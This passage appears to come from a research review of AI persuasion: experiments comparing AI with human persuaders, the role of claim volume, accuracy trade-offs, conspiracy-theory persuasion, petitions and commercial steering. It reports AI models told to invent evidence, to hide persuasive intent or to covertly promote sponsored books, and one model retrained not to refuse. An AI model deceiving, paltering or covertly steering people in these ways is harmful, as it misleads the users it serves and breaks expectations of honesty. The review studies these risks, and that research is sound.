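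The effects look larger in shorter follow-ups. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month. The two results can't be joined into a single curve because the topics and participants differed, but they suggest that measuring AI persuasion after a month would overestimate what is left after most of a year.

### Who resisted more

The AI's advantage over human persuaders depended most on what people thought beforehand. Its lead was 8.7 points among the quarter of participants whose initial views were least favourable, and 3.7 points among the quarter whose views were most favourable. Part of the reason is that people who already agree have less room to move. The same pattern appeared in the election experiments, where AI did more to win over opponents than to strengthen its candidate's existing support.

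Knowledge of the issue made a smaller difference. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less and by 5.4 among those who knew more. That knowledge reduced the AI's lead by less than a quarter, even though it should help a listener check a persuader's claims.

These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't directly measure who changed their minds least. The AI would have no lead among people who resisted both equally well or among people who gave in equally to both. But the figures suggest that AI is more persuasive than humans for all but a few groups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, and only initial attitude and knowledge clearly affected the size of the lead.

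### Why other studies found less

In formal debates, AI has done about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered the model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written what. The AI won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the human debaters, but no more convincing. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reported that a debating system built from several AI models performed at least as well as ten human debaters.

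With 100 debates, a result of 51.2% doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either side. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so newer models might do better. The format probably matters too, because in a debate an expert opponent answers the AI's arguments while the audience watches. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only the listener could object, and most listeners aren't expert debaters.

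Raters in the debate study also tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether a person or the AI had argued it. An AI that wins half its debates should therefore move an audience about as often as a good human debater. The study is evidence that AI's large lead in private conversation may not carry over to debates against a competent opponent.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found smaller effects. In two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on politics in schools. Some people read a single message, either general or tailored to their background. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing.

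Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, about as far as in similar studies of human persuasion. A conversation was no more effective than a single general message, and motivational interviewing often did worst. The conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with a typical 14 minutes in the later contests. GPT-4 was also an older model, and its instructions for arguing directly were to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade one another, so it may have behaved much as they do.

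Argyle and colleagues found that the tailored message was no more persuasive than the general one, whereas Salvi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did best with a profile of its opponent. Argyle and colleagues' result is more reliable because they compared tailored and general messages directly, with roughly 300 people in each group in each experiment, enough to detect a difference of about two points. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with human debaters. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the humans when it had a profile and not significantly more persuasive when it didn't, but this doesn't show that the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive. Tailoring might still matter more in a debate, where the AI can keep adjusting its argument.

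In a preprint titled *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. People who were strongly convinced of their initial arguments mostly stayed that way. Those who trusted AI more said that the conversations had changed their views more, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or, perhaps surprisingly, enjoyed thinking hard.

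The evidence doesn't support the word "only" in the title. The researchers asked people how convinced they were after each conversation but not before the first, so they would have missed any drop in confidence during the first week. They also had no comparison group that talked about something else. Participants judged for themselves how far their opinions had changed, which people may do badly.

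The task also differed. For the first three rounds, the software offered people ready-made replies that questioned the AI, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" These replies encouraged people to look for mistakes, which listeners in the persuasion experiments had to think of doing themselves. Carrillo and colleagues give some reason to think that repeated conversations don't steadily wear down strong convictions, but they didn't compare the AI with a human persuader.

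### Where people might still have the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion by text, which suits a language model. A speaker can use her voice, react to a puzzled look, and save the time she would spend typing. Canvassers in particular learn their trade in person. Earlier field experiments, including Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), found that canvassers' face-to-face conversations could change attitudes for a long time, whereas the canvassers' typed conversations had no detectable effect by the follow-up.

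Speech may help people persuade less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and another in which skilled, non-judgemental listening made video conversations no more persuasive. AI can also speak, so a fair comparison would have people and AI use the same medium.

The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Someone who gets a message from a friend or doctor has years of experience with the sender and reasons to care what the sender thinks. Earlier research on text messages about voting suggests that such relationships can make a message unusually effective. An AI that beats a stranger by five points might lose to a trusted friend who argues less well. The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who may have skills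 that debaters and canvassers lack.

Little was at stake for the listeners either. They gave opinions on policies or decided what to do with £1, and they had all volunteered for online studies. Someone deciding whether to have an operation or put her savings into a business would have more reason to check what she heard and take time to decide. She might also be more anxious to find an adviser who seemed to know the answer.

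## Why are machines more persuasive?

The best-supported explanation is that an AI can put far more information into a conversation than a person can in the same time. Listeners can't check most of it, and they seem to object less when they think they are talking to a machine. Confident wording, personal tailoring and patience matter less, at least in a single conversation. Researchers don't yet know why making more claims persuades people. The extra claims may change people's opinions more than their actions.

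### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest study of the question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out her views before arguing. The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence, with an average effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views were both less effective than the simplest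 instruction.

GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 of the conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the people who heard more claims were not easier to persuade to begin with. But the instructions also changed other things, such as the tone of the conversations, which may have affected persuasion too. Across only eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99.

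The researchers also tried several other ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Instructions to provide facts, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
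| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

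Later training can matter more than a model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. They predict that a hundred times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points.

The number of claims explains only part of these gains. Choosing between replies added 1.15 claims per conversation in the open-source models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points these models gained, so the chosen replies must have been more persuasive for other reasons too. The researchers estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the versions tested.

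### More persuasive and less accurate

An AI fact-checker with access to web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings were close to those of professionals. But changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. These are the shares of claims that the fact-checker rated as accurate:

| Model | With instructions to provide facts | With other instructions |
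|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of false claims a listener hears rises more steeply than these percentages, because the model also makes more claims. When instructed to provide facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which nine or ten would have been inaccurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which about two would have been inaccurate.

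Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. With this combination, conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or about seven inaccurate claims each. Across the whole study, the average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

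The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models were persuasive. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the model versions provides better evidence. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive.

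That is only mildly reassuring, because if a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a persuader who runs out of true claims can switch to false ones without becoming much less persuasive. The human limit here is a lack of time and knowledge to check the claims. But the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Training the open-source models on successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate without noticeably changing how persuasive the models were.

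### Slowing the AI down

In their later contests with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of volume more directly. The elite debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The models didn't keep to word limits exactly, so they adjusted the limit every day until the average length matched the debaters'.

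| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with full-speed AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 |

The debaters' claim count is an estimate from the rise that followed their coaching, 1.6 claims or 54%.

The slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters, with a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. It didn't lose its lead because people left early, since its conversations had almost as many turns as those of the full-speed AI (6.4 against 6.5). But listeners read far less, about 350 words from the slowed AI against 1,900 from the full-speed one, based on multiplying words per turn by the number of turns.

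Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of it. Ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only six or seven. This fits the idea that people missed the information more than the warmth.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The pattern also held among the human groups. Persuasiveness rose by a similar amount with each doubling in the number of claims, such as from five to ten or from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

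These results make volume the leading explanation, but the number of claims doesn't fully account for persuasion. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters in messages of similar length, but persuaded people no better. The debaters may have explained their claims more fully or chosen them better. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once, including message length, the wait between messages and the room it had to answer objections. A cleaner test would keep the messages long and fast but fill them with something other than factual claims.

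### Why more claims might persuade people

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways in which extra claims could persuade people, and their data can't tell them apart.

**Each additional claim may make a message slightly more persuasive.** Someone who hears ten relevant facts in favour of a policy has more reason to support it than someone who hears two. She is right to be more persuaded if the facts are true, but she is misled if they are false or one-sided and she has no time to check.

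**One of many claims may happen to persuade the listener.** Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of changing a particular listener's mind. The chance that at least one will do so is 41% with five claims, 72% with 12 and 98% with 37. A human persuader has to guess what will matter to the listener, whereas an AI can cover nearly everything. The listener can't have an answer ready for every point that somebody might raise.

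**The number of claims may itself persuade people.** People who don't want to weigh each argument may go by how many there are, as Petty and Cacioppo found with students who had little at stake. Because people's attention is limited, an AI that produced 37 weak claims would be more persuasive than those claims deserved.

All three explanations are compatible with the finding that extra claims help less and less. Later facts may overlap with earlier ones, the claim that fits may already have come up, or a list of 40 may look hardly more impressive than a list of 30. Researchers could learn more by adding weak claims to some conversations. If the number of claims is a cue, the extra ones should persuade people who are barely paying attention and put off people who are listening closely, as nine weak arguments did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment.

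### Arguing back less against a machine

How the listener behaves may matter as well as what the AI writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with Jung, in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

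Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about whether an AI can change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its programming. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to win them over, so we come up with objections. People who think a chatbot can't be won over have less reason to try.

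This draws on a human limit, which is that people do much of their critical thinking for an audience. Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to convince others would predict something similar. But a listener needs objections for her own sake, even if the AI never accepts them.

People may also be less defensive with AI because they trust its motives more. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek. Participants read a message against their own view on a policy issue, such as a case against vaccination for people who supported it. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the message and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. When people thought an AI had written it, they were more receptive, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile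 towards the other side. They thought AI was better informed and less biased than a person, and that it wasn't trying to persuade them.

That last belief can be badly wrong. It depends on people's habit of judging a message by the speaker's motives, which works poorly when they can't see the person with the motive. However, the Stanford experiments mostly measured openness, and an open-minded reader may still reject what she reads.

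Neither set of experiments explains the AI's lead over expert humans by itself. In the contests, nobody told the listeners whether their partner was an AI, so a label can't have made them argue less. Some probably guessed, because the AI could write 300 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down, listeners rated it 7.5 points more human-like. They may therefore have argued back more, which would have made it less persuasive for a reason unrelated to the number of claims. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, whoever they believe is writing.

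An experiment could separate these explanations by varying both what listeners believe about their partner and how much the partner writes. The AI's lead may plausibly come in part from listeners arguing back less, but nobody can say how much until someone runs that experiment.

### Confidence, tailoring and patience

An AI might persuade better than a person by sounding more confident, since people often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) suggested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, after an AI beat paid human persuaders in a quiz. The contests with experts don't support this explanation. In those contests, the AI used fewer emphatic words such as "absolutely" than the human persuaders did, though it also used fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Adjusting for these words didn't reduce its lead.

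Different things may persuade people in the two tasks. Someone choosing between two answers to a trivia question may have little to judge by except how sure her partner sounds. In a discussion of government policy, the persuader has much more to say and the listener has more to judge.

Personal tailoring has worried people at least since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for using voters' data in political campaigns. It would exploit each person's particular weak spots. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried tailoring in three ways. They told the model the listener's initial view and reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used personal details such as age, gender, education and party to choose between replies. Across the three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added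 more than one point. Argyle and colleagues had likewise found that tailored messages did no better than general ones.

So the same arguments seem to work on most people. This also counts a little against the idea that extra claims help because one of them fits the listener. If people differed greatly in which claims persuade them, giving a model a person's own reasons should have increased its persuasiveness more than it did.

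But even the untailored models could respond to whatever a listener wrote, so the experiments measured the benefit of knowing about listeners in advance, not of responding to them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no such difference, but their experiments were much smaller and their conversations shorter. Conversations also contain more text, so some of the gain may not come from answering people's particular doubts.

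**Patience.** An AI doesn't get tired or annoyed, and a listener may eventually give in to a persuader that never does. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) lists patience among the advantages of AI persuaders. But patience probably explains little of the AI's lead in the contests. The human persuaders showed no sign of tiring from one conversation to the next, and the slowed AI lost its lead even though it was just as patient as the full-speed one.

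Patience might matter more when people use an AI for hours at work. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer.

Being pleasant may help too. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also agreed with people more often and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands, while the humans were better at asking questions. People enjoyed talking to the AI more. It's hard to say how much of its success came from being agreeable and how much from writing more.

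AI can also create social pressure. Sasaki and Inaba had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader, usually alongside a second AI presented as another target of persuasion. People changed their attitudes more when they saw the second AI agree, and less when it kept disagreeing. An AI persuader can exploit the human tendency to conform by supplying other participants who agree with it, as well as arguments.

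### Changing minds and getting people to act

Information appears to be less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

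Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to give money to the organisation behind it.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One provided facts about the issue, using the approach that had worked best on attitudes in the *Science* study. Others encouraged people to plan when and how they would act, to make a series of increasingly specific commitments, or to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. The last let the model combine all the rest. These were the effects on signing for four of them:

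| Strategy | Increase in people signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Combining all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Giving people facts about the issue was one of the most effective ways to raise support for the petition but the least effective way to get them to sign it. In both experiments, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed their attitudes more, but didn't get more people to sign.

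The facts still had a large effect, adding 16 signatures for every 100 people, but they no longer worked better than other methods. This is probably because changes in attitudes and in signing depend on different people. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas it increased signing mainly among those who already had. Supporters need a reason to act now rather than another fact about child poverty, and the strategies that worked best relied on people's tendency to agree with a cause without acting on it.

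Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much each of the AI's eight strategies changed attitudes and how many people it got to sign, but this result is uncertain. The measured correlation was 0.18, and with so few strategies the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

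The kind of fact also seems to matter. In the donation experiment, the AI that outdid professional canvassers was instructed to explain what a gift would achieve rather than describe the problem. Participants rated it above the canvassers most clearly for helping them plan to give and leading them towards a commitment. However, signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are both small, quick acts. Facts could matter much more to someone deciding whether to vaccinate her child, who may have real doubts to settle before she acts.

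## Can people tell when a machine is misleading them?

People mostly can't tell when a machine is misleading them, at least during a single conversation about something they know little about. AI changed people's beliefs about as much when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them, and people rated the misleading arguments as stronger. People do better when they already know some of the answers, or when someone tells them afterwards which claims were false. This is a problem for the view that a machine that persuades with evidence will mostly lead people towards the truth.

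### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

The 2024 study in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories did not test whether it could also talk people into them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand later joined a larger team to test both, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The team reported the results in a preprint, which it has since revised.

Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The AI then argued for the theory in conversations with half of the participants, chosen at random, and against it with the other half. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that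 some of what they read might not be accurate.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse requests. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o and produced similar results, so the model's standard safeguards did little to protect people.

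The AI's arguments seemed stronger to people who heard it argue for the conspiracy theory than to people who heard it argue against the theory. The first group also said the AI gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Anyone who judged the conversation by how informative it felt would have been more inclined to trust the AI that was misleading them.

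None of the experiments had a comparison group that talked about something else. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is good evidence that the AI could move people either way. But the claim that it moved them equally far assumes their beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. If just thinking about a conspiracy theory for a few minutes lowers belief by two points, the AI's real effects would have been 15.6 points upwards and 10.1 downwards. The participants were also undecided by design, so the results don't show how easily an AI could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory.

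The largest changes of mind did tend to be toward the truth. About 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Some participants may have heard an explanation that settled the matter for them, and such an explanation is easier to give when the theory is false.

After the conversation, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have made things up. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the conversation with them and rebutted each false claim. Their belief in the theory typically fell below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory had the same kind of follow-up, and their belief stayed lower.

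This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately, and the correcting AI had the whole conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions. People misled at home would rarely get such a correction. The participants also relied on the second AI to pick out the false claims, and they again moved in the direction an AI was arguing.

To see who was easiest to persuade, the researchers also added how far the AI could raise each group's belief to how far it could lower it. The total was larger among people who trusted AI more, and smaller among people who used AI often and, to a lesser extent, among the more educated. But barely moving in either direction is a sign of general scepticism rather than an ability to tell when the AI is misleading.

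### When the AI has to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its ability to raise belief in conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but did not change its ability to lower belief.

Part of the reduction occurred because the AI didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction. The exact figures are uncertain because the comparison is between separate experiments, and people in the third were about ten years younger on average.

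An AI can also mislead people by using only true statements to create a false impression, which the researchers call "paltering". Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and five in the third. For example, someone arguing that NASA faked the Moon landings could truthfully say that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that NASA erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk, and that nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A listener who checked all three statements would find them true and could end up more misled than before. The doctor who mentions only the favourable trials does something similar, though she believes her conclusion.

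The fourth experiment tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

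The fourth model, GPT-5.2, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Fewer than 4% of its claims in those conversations were false. So people who talked to GPT-5.2 ended up with more accurate beliefs, but only because of how the model behaved. Similar people believed Grok and Gemini when most of what those models said in support of the theory was untrue.

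People were more careful about what they would say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory lowered the share willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22. Hearing the case for the theory from Claude or Grok raised the share willing to post in support by only about nine points, which could have been due to chance, and Gemini had even less effect.

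This wasn't because the AI had changed fewer private beliefs. Even people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the AI argued for were affected more by the case against the theory than by the case for it. They may have worried about looking foolish if the theory turned out to be false. That worry would slow the spread of false beliefs, but nobody actually posted anything. People can also vote or refuse a vaccine without telling anyone why.

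### A quiz with right and wrong answers

The participants in those experiments had little to check the AI against, but Liu and colleagues gave people a better chance to do so. In their first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. The partner had to steer them toward the right answer on some questions, chosen at random, and toward the wrong answer on the rest.

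Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help. They weren't allowed to search the web.

| Quiz takers | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 |
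| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 |
| Alone (no steering) | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 |

Claude helped quiz takers more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and hurt them more when it argued for the wrong one. The last column is a rough calculation from these averages that treats each recommended answer as a claim the quiz taker could accept or reject. By this measure, people were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones whether they talked to Claude, talked to a person or worked alone. They accepted more of Claude's answers, both right and wrong, and the conversations don't seem to have helped them tell the two apart.

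Participants' own knowledge protected them to some extent. Even when Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose the right one more often than not. But Claude argued for the right answer on only half the questions, and its advice was no use to people who couldn't tell which half. Averaged over both kinds of question, people who talked to Claude scored about 1.5 points lower than those who worked alone.

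The second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. People who took this quiz alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek raised that to 83.6% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong ones. It was better than human persuaders at misleading quiz takers but not detectably better at helping them. This comparison is weaker because the second experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues used those from the first. In both experiments, quiz takers had more room to get worse than to get better, because they would have answered most questions correctly without a persuader.

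Quiz takers grew warier of the AI over the course of the quiz. At the first question, they chose the answer Claude argued for about 13 points more often than the answer a human persuader argued for, but this lead shrank by about one point with every question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, where its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, its success rate fell by 0.5 points per question, which could have been chance. DeepSeek's persuasiveness declined in much the same way, while that of the human persuaders held steady.

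A ten-question quiz provides some of the best evidence that people can learn to tell when a machine is misleading them. Quiz takers seem to have learned by catching Claude arguing for a wrong answer. Claude's overall success rate dropped from 72.6% to 60.5% after a question on which the quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no difference. However, people had to know the answer to at least one question to catch the AI, and the lower figure covers Claude's good advice as well as its bad advice. Ten quick questions also give people far more chances to test an adviser than one long conversation about a single policy.

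### False claims that feel informative

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more directly whether listeners noticed false claims in the contests between AI and expert humans. They fact-checked what the persuaders wrote and asked listeners afterwards whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and listeners' suspicions was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of inaccurate claims therefore accounted for only about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion.

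The fact-checking was automated, and its mistakes would make any real relationship look weaker. But other results support the same conclusion. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely to people changing their opinions. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

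People are only slightly better than chance at spotting human liars, so it would be surprising if they could spot false statistics in a machine's text. A listener may not even be judging the speaker's honesty, because she is thinking about the policy being discussed.

A conversation with an AI may also distort the memories people would use to check it. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes an experiment in which 180 people read a news article, and most of them then either discussed it with a chatbot or read an AI summary of it. Those whose chatbot mixed false details into the discussion later had the most false memories of the article. They also remembered the fewest true details and were less sure of the ones they got right. The groups had only 36 people each, so the results need repeating, but they suggest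 that rereading the article is a safer check than relying on memory.

### Shoppers who don't notice the steering

An AI that recommends products can mislead people about its motives even if it describes every product accurately. In the preprint *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and others asked one of five AI models for suggestions.

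Afterwards, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
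| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People who talked to an AI chose sponsored books about as often as people who used a search page, but when the AI was told to promote those books, the share who chose one nearly tripled. Only 22% of the people it was steering noticed any bias. About 80% of the books those people named were sponsored, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious in the first place.

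The AI seldom had to lie. It described the sponsored books warmly and at length, but gave the others short, flat descriptions with added warnings. This unfavorable treatment of the other books was more closely linked to people's choices than anything the AI did to promote the sponsored ones, although the experiment can't show that it caused those choices. A shopper who fact-checked the recommendations would have found little wrong, so to detect the bias she would have had to notice the difference in tone and wonder about the reason for it.

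Telling the AI to hide its intentions made it less persuasive but about half as likely to be caught. The warning and labels had little clear effect on what people chose, though they may have helped somewhat, since a reasonable range for the change runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of one. The low detection score in the group given the warning and labels may also exaggerate how much people missed, because someone who saw "Sponsored" beside a book might not have called it bias when the system had been open about it.

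Whether the steering harmed the shoppers is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, those the AI had steered were as likely as anyone else to keep the book. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But in every group at least 61% of people took the dollar, although the books cost $7.40 on average, so few can have cared much about their choice. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of all the people steered by an AI changed their minds and gave up their book. A company that paid for promotion might have chosen worse or more expensive books, and these shoppers would probably not have noticed that either.

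### Does persuasion by evidence favour the truth?

The hopeful view of AI persuasion began with the debunking research. In 2024, Bonnefon and Bago, in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, welcomed the results as evidence that AI could help people form accurate beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovene version of an article for MIT Technology Review, argued that many believers in conspiracy theories are fairly rational but misinformed. Someone who thinks the US government destroyed the World Trade Center may have heard, correctly, that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. On this view, that person needs to learn that it does burn hot enough to take away more than half of the steel's strength.

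In *Language models are persuasive*, a December 2025 newsletter article, Stafford extended the argument to AI persuasion in general. The large studies of voters and of British policy had found that AI persuades people mainly by giving them facts and arguments, much as people persuade each other. There were no magic words that could make people believe anything. He also argued that false beliefs are hard to keep up, because other people argue back and events eventually show who was right, and that people will stop trusting models if they start to lie. He compared models to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without anyone thinking of books as a manipulation machine.

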